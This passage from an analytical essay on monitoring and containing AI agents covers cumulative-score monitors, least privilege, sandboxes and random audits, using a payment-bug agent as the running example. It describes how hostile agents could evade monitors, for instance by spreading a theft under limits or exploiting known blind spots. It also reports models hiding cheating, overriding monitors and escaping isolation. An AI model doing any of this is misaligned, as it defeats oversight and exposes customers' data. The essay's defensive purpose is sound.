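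Suppose a sharper sign than before, such as reading a customer's full card details, appears in 40% of a hostile agent's actions and 10% of an honest agent's. Each action with the sign multiplies the total by 4, and each action without it multiplies the total by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the sign appears in an agent's first, third, fifth and sixth actions, the total goes 4, 2.7, 10.7, 7.1, 28, 114. It passes 90 on the sixth action, so the monitor raises an alarm. Six actions without the sign would bring the total down to 0.09, and the monitor would clear the agent.

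Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same two error rates. Its flaw for monitoring agents is that it stops once it clears one, so an agent cleared after six good actions can misbehave from the seventh on without the test detecting it.

With a cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories, the monitor never clears an agent. It adds the logarithm of each ratio to a total and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so an agent can't build up credit through good behaviour. The table shows the chart applied to an agent that shows no sign for six actions and then changes. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.5, the logarithm of 90.

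| Action | Sign present | Added to the total | Total without resetting | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | No | −0.41 each | −2.43 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | +1.39 | −1.05 | 1.39 |
| 8 | Yes | +1.39 | 0.34 | 2.77 |
| 9 | No | −0.41 | −0.07 | 2.37 |
| 10 | Yes | +1.39 | 1.32 | 3.75 |
| 11 | Yes | +1.39 | 2.71 | 5.14 |

The chart raises an alarm on the eleventh action. The ordinary total is only 2.71 by then, because the agent's first six actions lowered it.

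But a chart that never clears an agent will eventually raise a false alarm about every honest one. An alarm level of 4.5 guarantees an average of at least 90 honest actions between false alarms, which could still mean several in one afternoon. Raising the level to 11.5 guarantees an average of at least 100,000, or 250 afternoons, but the chart then takes about 37 actions to catch a hostile agent instead of about 14.

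With the weaker sign described earlier (13% against 10%), it takes about 2,500 actions to reach the higher level. That is more than six afternoons of work, so a monitor that starts over each session would almost never reach it.

### What banks learned from adding up cash

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government since 1972. Customers could avoid a report by splitting one deposit into several, so the Treasury has required banks since 1987 to add related transactions together before applying the threshold, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

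The current version of *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank adds up transactions across all its domestic branches, with separate totals for cash paid in and cash taken out. Four deposits of $3,000 at four branches on the same day therefore lead to a report for $12,000. A deposit of $9,000 each day from Monday to Friday doesn't lead to one, although the bank may still have to file a different kind of report if it finds the pattern suspicious.

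Investigators often come across these reports. In 66.8% of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the US tax authority, opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report, and 89.1% of those had at least one report that added transactions together (IRS, 2026). That is about 60% of all the investigations it opened. But the figures don't show how common such reports are among people who did nothing wrong, and any business that handles a lot of cash will have some. The IRS was also arguing for keeping the threshold where it is.

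Few investigations start from a cash report. The *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, implies that about 1% of the tax authority's new investigations did. GAO puts the average at about 35 investigations a year for 2020 to 2022. Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect. GAO estimated that 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the reports important to their work, though 90% could have used reports of suspicious activity instead.

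The rule may have achieved more by making evasion harder. Many officials told GAO that criminals know about the reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, and that this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways. From 2019 to 2023, banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of apparent splitting each year. An AI operator could hope for the same effect, because a hostile agent that has to spread a theft over weeks to stay under a limit takes less each day and gives the company more time to notice.

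In return, the government received 21.5 million reports in fiscal 2025, by FinCEN's count, up from 20.5 million the year before. These totals include reports of single large transactions. GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023. The true share is probably higher, because some agencies also read reports on their own systems, and a search can display part of a report without recording that anyone opened it.

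Much of the volume comes from a reporting threshold that has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. In an earlier review, GAO cited an estimate that doubling the threshold would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% in 2018. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, now before the U.S. House, would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported support among both Democrats and Republicans for an increase.

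The IRS replies that in nearly half of its new investigations, the main subject had a report for less than $20,000. Some of those people will also have had larger reports, so a higher threshold would miss fewer of them than that figure suggests. An operator setting a limit on an agent's daily lookups faces the same choice and should at least write a review date into the rule.

### How long a history to keep

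The cash rule for banks covers one business day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires ordinary businesses to add up related cash payments over 12 months. A short window takes little work to monitor and is easy to explain, but anyone who knows its length can wait until it ends before acting again.

If an agent makes two unneeded lookups a day for ten days, a one-day window gives a ratio of 1.3^2, or 1.7, while a ten-day window gives 1.3^20, or 190. A company that can't keep a long history of every action could keep one for the few kinds that matter most, such as reading personal data or changing permissions.

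Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company wants to detect cyberattacks and weapons work in which no single request looks harmful. Anthropic has also seen people use compromised accounts to attack the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. These cases support keeping a long history better than any calculation here does, although Anthropic was defending a decision that some customers will dislike.

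A long history is much less useful if the monitor reads only a random sample of actions. If it read one action in four, it would see about five of the twenty lookups, and the ratio would fall from 190 to 3.7. A company that can read only a quarter of its agents' work would do better to read a quarter of the sessions in full, or better still, to follow a quarter of the agents across all their sessions.

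A red team can measure how long the window needs to be by carrying out the same theft at several speeds, such as over an afternoon, a week and the whole three weeks, and counting the records stolen before the first alarm. If the slowest theft takes 50,000 records unnoticed and the fastest takes 200, the company needs a longer window more than it needs a better monitor.

### Which sessions and agents to link

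An agent shouldn't get a new allowance by starting another session, much as a bank customer can't get one by going to another branch. The simplest ways to link an agent's sessions are by the user who started it, the task it is working on, and the account or password it uses.

Linking different agents is harder. If twenty agents each read 100 customer records, a limit of 200 records per agent would miss all of them. The company could instead count by target, adding up the customer records that all agents read that day. Cooperating agents may hide their connection, but the total would still include every record they read.

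Banks have a similar problem with businesses that share an owner. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) followed an earlier ruling about a person who owned three separately incorporated businesses but moved money as if they were one, regularly using one firm's account to pay the others' expenses. Comparable signs that agents are working together would be shared files, messages between them, or one agent using a password that another found.

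Pooling the actions of several agents can hide a hostile one. With the weak sign from earlier, each action by a hostile agent adds 0.0046 on average to the logarithm of the ratio, and each action by an honest agent subtracts 0.0043. If the company pools one hostile agent with two equally busy honest ones, the total falls on average, and the monitor assigns a lower probability to something being wrong.

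Banks have the opposite problem, because their totals only go up. One large bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 parties. Investigators said that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened 52% of the reports with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports. GAO warns, however, that a report with more names may simply match more searches. An alert that covers hundreds of agents is likewise likely to attract attention just because it covers so many. Companies should link agents when some evidence suggests they share an aim, and keep each agent's own total as well.

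### Which actions need a stated purpose

A company can make each sign stronger instead of collecting more weak ones. Suppose the payment agent has to give a ticket number before it opens a customer's record, and the system checks that the ticket names that customer. Honest agents might open a record without a matching ticket in 1% of their actions. If hostile agents still do so in 10%, each unmatched lookup has a ratio of 10. Four independent unmatched lookups have a combined ratio of 10,000, which raises the odds that the agent is hostile from 1 in 10,000 to even. Reaching even odds took 36 lookups with a ratio of 1.3.

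The system must be able to check the agent's stated purpose against a record the agent didn't write. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, forbids banks from identifying a customer on a cash report only as a "known customer". They have to record the specific identification they relied on, such as a driving licence number. "Needed for debugging" likewise gives a monitor nothing to check, so the monitor shouldn't accept it.

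If the payment agent had to state a purpose 400 times in an afternoon, it would produce boilerplate. GAO found that about 75% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the industry code that banks fill in on many cash reports, and about 60% rarely or never used the customer's gender. A sensible rule might require a purpose only when the agent opens customer records, uses a password, sends data outside the company, changes permissions or deletes logs.

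### Privacy, cost and false suspicion

An agent's transcript contains the engineer's instructions and the customers' data, and a monitor that links sessions by user also records that user's working day. Anthony (2026), in testimony to Congress, criticised a "complete lack of oversight" of the US cash-reporting law and objected to banks reporting customers because a transaction fell below the $10,000 threshold. Anthropic's plan has a similar difficulty, because some of its customers chose the service on the understanding that it would keep none of their data.

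A company can partly address this by storing less. A cumulative sum needs only one number per agent and a short list of the actions that raised it, so the company can delete the full text sooner. It can also record who opens the list and forbid managers from using it to judge staff. But investigating an alarm will often require the full text, so a company that deletes it early will sometimes be unable to find out what happened. It seems reasonable to keep full text longest where an agent could do irreversible harm, and to tell users which systems those are.

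The cost objection is strongest where people have to do the work. ICBA (2025), which represents America's community banks, complained that outdated thresholds force its members to spend money on technology, staff time and training. One large bank told GAO that it collected details from anyone handing over $500 or more, in case their transactions passed $10,000 later in the day. However, American Banker's *Government Study Hurts Case for CTR Relief* reports an older GAO survey in which half of the institutions called filing very or somewhat simple. Their software cost $30,000 to $70,000 and also served other purposes.

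Adding up scores across an AI agent's actions takes almost no extra computation, because the monitor scores each action once and updates a total instead of rereading the session before every decision. Human reviews and interruptions are the main burden. OpenAI made the first version of its whole-run monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

False suspicion falls mostly on people whose honest work looks unusual. Grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations are among the businesses named most often in cash reports, yet agencies open the reports about them less often than average. Banks are allowed to exempt some regular customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom did, because an exemption took more time and carried more legal risk than filing the report. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know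 Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may now consider how long a bank has known a customer.

An AI operator should be wary of copying that last idea, since the XZ Utils attacker had spent two years becoming well known. The operator can instead compare each agent with others doing the same job. A fraud-investigation agent opens hundreds of unrelated accounts in a day, but if other agents on that job do too, the ratio for each lookup is close to 1 and the total stays low. Unlike an exemption, this keeps the agent monitored, so the monitor can still detect if it starts sending the account data somewhere.

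## Outside programs and limits on what an agent may run

When the payment agent runs the project's tests, the monitor reads one short line. The test program then loads the company's own code and perhaps 300 outside packages, any of which can open files, connect to the internet or start another program.

### Why a better monitor isn't enough

A command that downloads and starts a tool looks the same whether the tool is harmless or harmful, so a monitor that sees only the command can't block 90% of the harmful downloads without also blocking 90% of the harmless ones. A more capable monitor can make better use of the context, for example by checking whether a bug fix needs the tool at all. This leaves fewer commands that it can't tell apart, but on those it still does no better than a weak monitor.

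The monitor could read the tool before the agent runs it. This works fairly well for a short script, as long as the file the monitor read is the file that runs. But a program may download more code after it starts.

No reviewer can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will send data out. If a checker could do this, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to prove that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A company can still protect itself by having its monitor refuse any program it can't analyze, but the monitor will then refuse some harmless ones.

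Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require predicting what a program will do. If the agent's environment contains no customer records and has no route to them, no program that starts there can copy them, even if nobody has read it. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of attempts to copy the payment company's two million customer records. Each attempt then exposes 400,000 records on average, and halving the miss rate still leaves 200,000. Giving the agent 50 transactions instead of the whole database limits the exposure to those 50, even if the monitor misses every attempt.

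### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it can't release the data. It also sets out eight design principles, of which least privilege and complete mediation matter most here.

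Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an attack and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. For agents, Casper and Mindermann recommend tying permissions to the current task, so that they change with it and any extension needs explicit approval. An agent allowed to read transactions while tracing a double charge would lose that permission when it moved on to fixing a button.

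Nobody knows in advance exactly what a bug fix will involve, so it is difficult for the company to decide what to allow the agent to do. The agent stalls if it has too few permissions, but unneeded ones stay in place because they cause no problems for a while.

Permissions to change permissions are also easy to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether someone could ever open a file, you also have to check who can change the file's access rules, and who can grant or remove that permission. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automatic check caught the mistake. The company could also have made it impossible by letting the agent grant only read-only roles.

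Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Beyond the check on the command that starts a program, the operating system has to check each file the program opens and each connection it makes, and do the same for any further programs it starts. Fixed rules can manage this because each check takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a test run opened 50,000 files and an AI monitor spent one second on each, the checks alone would take nearly 14 hours. However, fixed rules don't account for purpose, so an agent allowed to read a file can read it for a bad reason.

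Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. A "don't ask again" button reuses an earlier approval in the same way, and the program the command runs may also have changed.

### Lists of approved programs

A system with a list of approved programs refuses to start anything else. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is permitted to listing what is forbidden, because mistakes are easier to notice. If someone leaves a useful tool off an approved list, the agent gets stuck and somebody soon notices, but a dangerous tool left off a banned list will run, possibly with no sign of the mistake.

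Approving an interpreter undoes most of the benefit of limiting which commands an agent may run. An interpreter, such as Python, runs other programs, so approving Python approves any program written in it. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own approval rules for shell commands by June 2026. It said 5% allowed every command and another 43% had a rule approving an interpreter, which has much the same effect. Auto mode now sets such rules aside.

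A company can approve "run this project's tests" instead of Python. That is much narrower, but the agent also edits the tests, so it still partly controls what they do. The list of approved programs only controls which programs start, so limiting what they can reach requires a separate control.

### Isolation and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which programs can reach only the files and connections that the operator has provided. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code that limits access to both files and the network. Anthropic argued that neither limit works without the other, because an agent with free network access could send out any passwords it can read, and an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Casper and Mindermann note that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has network access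 off by default and can edit only the project's own files.

A sandbox is quick to set up. On Linux, Anthropic's version relies on two small packages, one to enforce the file limits and one to relay network traffic. Anthropic's engineers still call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because people have to configure each new capability. An isolated copy may also behave differently from the real system. For example, a bug that causes a double charge only when a live connection drops might never appear in a simulation.

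*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends single-use environments where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. It also recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks, but the agencies think it may also suit companies that only use them.

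A strict network list stops the agent from looking up error messages or installing new packages. A company can partly make up for this by keeping internal copies of common packages and manuals.

Harm can still occur over permitted connections. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that such failures were among those that led Anthropic to revise its designs. In another case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. If the company keeps its private code on the same site, a rule based on addresses can't distinguish a public upload from a private one. Auto mode now also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination.

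Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out in July. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A sandbox can also work perfectly and still allow too much. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's runs never had to escape, because they could do more than the institute had meant to authorise.

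### Signed records of where software came from

A publisher can calculate a fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key. A fuller record also lists the source code and build system that produced the file. Before starting a program, the agent's environment calculates the fingerprint again and doesn't run the program if the fingerprint has changed. The company then knows that it is running the program it reviewed. Casper and Mindermann cite industry principles that ask for such records for AI models, agents' tools and the data that shapes an agent's behaviour.

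The main drawback is delay. If the company takes a week to approve each new version, it also waits a week for each security fix.

A signature shows where a program came from, but not whether it is safe. The backdoored release of XZ Utils did come from the project, so a valid signature would not have revealed the backdoor. A record of how the release was built might have. Freund found that part of the backdoor was in the release package but not in the project's public source code, so the package would have failed a check that it was built only from that code.

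Companies can mostly choose whether to do any of this. Casper and Mindermann describe least privilege as a baseline for agent security that is not yet enforceable regulation. NIST is preparing more detailed American guidance in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt its standard security controls to AI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that name for AI. NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but by late October it had issued only an outline for predictive AI.

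### The payment agent before and after

The payment agent started with roughly the same access as the engineer who assigned it the double-charge bug. The table shows one way to redesign its permissions and the harm each change rules out if the company configures it correctly.

| Permission before | Permission after | Harm ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change all of the company's code | Read the payment code, and change only the charging module and its tests | Altering the login rules or the monitor's settings |
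| Query and edit the live database | Read 50 affected transactions, without names or card numbers | Copying customer records or deleting the transaction log |
| Run any command on the engineer's computer | Run listed programs in an environment that the company deletes after the task | Leaving a program running on the engineer's computer |
| Connect to any address | Connect to the company's package store and a simulated payment service | Sending code or data to an outside server |
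| Install any package | Install versions whose fingerprints the company has approved | Running an outside program that nobody has vetted |
| Use the engineer's passwords | Use its own account, which expires that evening and can't grant access | Acting as the engineer in other systems |
| Put the fix into live use | Propose the fix for someone else to approve | Releasing code that nobody has reviewed |

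Suppose the agent now tries to bring in an outside program and send customer records out. The package store doesn't carry the program. If the agent wrote its own version as part of the tests, that version would have access to only 50 anonymous transactions, and the gateway would block its connection. The monitor hasn't improved, but the attack now succeeds only if several of the company's limits fail. One misconfiguration could still defeat more than one of them, for example by giving the environment a route to both the live database and the internet.

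The agent can still put a flaw in the code it is supposed to fix. That code will run with the payment system's permissions instead of the agent's, so the payment system needs least privilege too.

The redesign also takes up the engineer's time. If 6 of the agent's 400 actions need something outside the new limits, and each request takes five minutes to settle, the engineer spends half an hour per fix, or 15 hours a week for 30 fixes. If four of the six requests are for the same payment manual, adding a copy to the environment would cut the total to five hours a week without restoring any of the dangerous permissions.

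### Do people leave the limits on?

Engineers switch off protections that slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that users could not leave a large task running unattended under the product's cautious default, and that some developers bypassed the checks. In Anthropic's later figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

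Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear about more of them. The sample wasn't representative, but there is no obvious reason a more typical group would be much more careful.

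This evidence is stronger against permission prompts than against fixed limits. A prompt interrupts people whether or not anything is wrong, while a network limit interferes only when the agent needs a blocked address. The 62% also includes both people who skip every check and people who clicked a button once. Some of the sessions that bypassed prompts may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping prompts can be reasonable. Anthropic's figures don't show how often people disable the sandbox.

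Many developers want limits on agents. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, several developers had restricted their agents' permissions without guidance from their employers, and one was alarmed to realise mid-session that the agent could run scripts on his computer.

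People who want limits on an agent aren't necessarily good at writing them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI model. It is therefore probably better for the company to set the limits centrally. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

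A looser limit can protect more than a tight one if engineers switch it off less often. If a tight limit stops 95% of attacks but is switched off in 25% of sessions, it stops about 71% of attacks overall. A looser limit that stops 80% and stays on in 98% of sessions stops about 78% overall. An adaptive attacker widens the gap by waiting for a session without limits. Engineers have less reason to switch everything off if they can get a single exception within minutes, and the company can make each exception expire when the task ends.

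A red team that tests only the official settings will miss this problem. The company could instead copy the settings from the computers of ten randomly chosen engineers and have the red team start from those.

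## Defending against an attacker who knows the monitor

Even after the company cuts its permissions, the payment agent can still write code and read transactions, so a monitor has to catch any harm the agent can do with the permissions it keeps. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of the 1,000 harmful actions the agent could take. An agent that picks one at random gets past the monitor 2% of the time, but an agent that knows which 20 the monitor misses gets past it nearly every time.

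Even rough knowledge of the monitor helps an attacker a lot. Suppose the agent can only guess which actions the monitor will miss, and its guesses include 18 of the 20 actions that the monitor misses and 49 of the 980 that it catches. If the agent picks one of these 67 at random, the monitor misses it 27% of the time, about 13 times the 2% miss rate the company would report.

A company can also raise its monitor's average score without stopping the best attack. During the period its April report covers, Anthropic switched to a monitor that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Against ten medium-effort strategies from METR's exercise, the old monitor scored 5 out of 10 and the new one scored 7.5. The best human strategy got past both. The 7.5 is probably too high, because the METR tester had mostly practised against the old monitor.

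Anthropic nevertheless treated the known gaps in its coverage as more like a fixed drop in the catch rate than an opening its model would exploit. Its models didn't name these gaps when asked to guess the most important weaknesses, but that is weak evidence, because a model that planned to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it. The monitor also stopped 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by AI models that had been given varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy. This is better evidence, but the test needs repeating with each new model.

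### Kerckhoffs's principle and the lesson from image classifiers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Users can replace a leaked key in minutes, but redesigning a system may take months, and they may never learn that the design has leaked.

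An AI monitor has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. A random choice that the company makes again each time, such as which sessions to audit in depth, comes closer than the monitor's instructions do. The company can rewrite the instructions, but the monitor may keep its old blind spots, as Anthropic's did.

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label pictures, learned to take Kerckhoffs seriously after seeing many defences fail. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Designers would show that a new defence stopped the known attacks, and then somebody would break it with a variation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the next attack has to take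 the change into account.

The same paper suggested scoring a defence on each image by the attack that works best on that image. This way of scoring matters for monitors too. Suppose three methods of attack each succeed on 20 of 100 tasks, and no two succeed on the same task. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who chooses the right method for each task succeeds on 60%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, found no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. It also warned against simply running existing attacks with their default settings, because their inventors had tuned them to earlier defences. Designers found this advice hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recently published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive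 attacks. One likely reason is that designers test the attacks they can think of, which are the ones they built the defence to stop.

The problem returned with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences against harmful prompts and planted instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

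Those attackers could make far more attempts than a company should allow an agent. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker who receives only ordinary answers can't tell whether an attack has worked. Offline monitoring likewise gives the agent no feedback while it works. But if a monitor explains why it blocked an action, a hostile agent learns where the boundary is. Claude Code's auto mode limits this by bringing in the user after repeated blocks. A company could also send the full explanation to the engineer and give the agent a shorter one.

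### How much random inspection is enough

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether someone else follows the rules. People have applied such models to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a version in which the inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as reliably and as soon as possible.

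Suppose the company picks a random share *q* of agent sessions and audits each one in depth. If a session contains an attack, the audit detects it with probability *d*. An attack that nobody detects gains the agent *G*, an attack that the audit detects costs it *L*, and honest work leaves it at zero. The chance of catching any one attack is *qd*, so the agent's expected return from attacking is

(1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdL*.

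This is below zero when *qd*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *G*. Attacking therefore doesn't pay if

*q* > *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*)).

With *G* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.8, the company has to audit more than 1/(0.8 × 10), or 12.5%, of sessions. At exactly 12.5%, the agent has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, so its expected gain is zero. The table shows how the threshold changes if the gain stays at 1.

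| Loss if caught | Audit detects 80% of attacks | Audit detects 40% | Audit detects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | No share is enough |
| 9 | 12.5% | 25% | No share is enough |
| 99 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows the limit of random inspection. The agent can't predict which sessions somebody will audit, but it can still learn what the auditor tends to miss. If it knows of a flaw that the auditor never recognises, *d* is zero for that flaw, and even auditing every session won't deter the agent. The audit should therefore work differently from the everyday monitor, for example by having a person run the code and check where the data went.

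A detection rate of 80% is realistic against an attacker who hasn't studied the auditor. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor detected 81.5% of the unsafe records in one collection and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, a company that audited 125 of 1,000 honest sessions would get about 15 false alarms. If the attacker may have studied the auditor, the company should assume a lower detection rate and audit more sessions.

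#### Random or targeted

Auditing every eighth session also covers 12.5% of sessions, but an agent that works out the pattern can attack in the sessions in between. Auditing only the sessions that look suspicious has a similar weakness, because an agent can avoid an audit by looking ordinary.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined this problem in a different setting, where AI models report which factors influenced an answer. When the chance of an audit depended on the report, a simulated rational agent left factors out. It reported truthfully again once the researchers added a minimum audit rate that didn't depend on the report. Five real models also concealed more under the report-dependent rule, though the researchers treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction.

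A company can keep its targeted audits and add a minimum rate of random audits for everything else. The random audits need not waste much effort. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of audits during training, a thousand random audits improved the models' answers about as much as a thousand targeted ones.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for leaving some steps unmonitored because they seem harmless. He argues that a company should never leave any zone completely unmonitored, even if nobody can think of a way to misuse it, and that a small random chance of review would be easy to add. That seems right, because even reviews too rare to deter an attack could alert the company to unexpected activity.

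#### Announcing the audit share

The company doesn't need to hide how often it audits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector also announces its procedures in advance, and under reasonable assumptions the other party then obeys the rules.

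Committing to an audit rate helps because audits look wasteful when they successfully deter attacks. After a year in which audits find nothing, a manager may cut the rate from 15% to 2%, which makes attacking worthwhile again. A written commitment, with a named person who has to approve any cut, makes this less likely. The company can disclose the 15% rate, but it has to keep the random draw secret.

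### Would an AI agent be deterred?

The calculation assumes that the agent has something to lose. An employee who steals customer records risks prison, but an agent might face only the end of a session that was about to end anyway. Retraining or withdrawing the model would be a larger loss, but only to an agent with aims that extend beyond the session. If *L* is zero, the threshold is 1/0.8, or 125%, so no amount of auditing deters the attack.

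Some models react to inspection, though not always by behaving better. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward. When the model was told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. Anthropic also reported that a model it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in simulations. If a real agent reacted this way, announcing audits would make them less likely to detect its attacks, an effect that the formula leaves out.

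Telling models that somebody is watching may have little effect if being watched has no consequences. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models hints and recorded whether their reasoning mentioned them. Models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of ordinary trials and in 21.8% of trials where they were told that somebody was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the notice didn't threaten a penalty for leaving out the hints, so the experiment tested the effect of observation and provides little evidence about whether penalties would deter models.

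Penalties during training change behaviour. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime implies that a 1% chance of a fine of 100 deters a risk-neutral person as well as a 50% chance of a fine of 2. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested this by varying the audit probability while holding the expected fine constant. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. The rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability. That is a reason to audit more often instead of raising the fines. However, the models adjusted over many rounds of training, and a deployed agent considering a single attack has no such experience to learn from.

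Incidents during real work are also hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive. No agent in the listed incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the logs. The agents may have feared detection, but it is at least as likely that they weren't thinking about monitors at all. An agent that erased its logs would also be less likely to appear on such a list.

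There isn't good evidence that today's agents weigh the risk of an audit as the formula assumes. Overeager agents and honestly mistaken ones don't, because they don't think they are violating anything. A company can use the formula to set a minimum audit share, but it should also work out what happens if deterrence fails completely.

#### Catching an agent that isn't deterred

If auditors review 12.5% of attempts and detect 80% of those they review, each attempt has a 10% chance of detection. If detections are independent across attempts, the chance of catching the agent within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

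| Attempts | Chance of catching the agent at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 29 | 95% |

An agent that keeps trying will probably get caught, but it succeeds nine times on average before that happens. If each success exposes 50 transactions, an average of 450 are exposed before the agent is caught. A single success is a disaster if it exposes the whole customer database. To bring the average down to one success, the company would need a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, which means auditing 62.5% of sessions.

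These figures also assume that each audit has an independent 80% chance of detecting the attack. Suppose instead that the auditor always detects four out of five kinds of attack and never detects the fifth, and that the agent picks one kind at random and keeps using it. The chance of catching the agent within ten attempts falls only from 65% to 59%. But more attempts can never raise that chance above 80%, and it is zero if the agent knows which kind the auditor misses and uses only that kind.

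The timing of inspections also matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections that are useful only if they detect a violation within a critical time. A flaw in the payment code might only need to be found before the next release, but a transfer of customer records to a stranger has to be caught before it finishes, so an audit the next day would be too late.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

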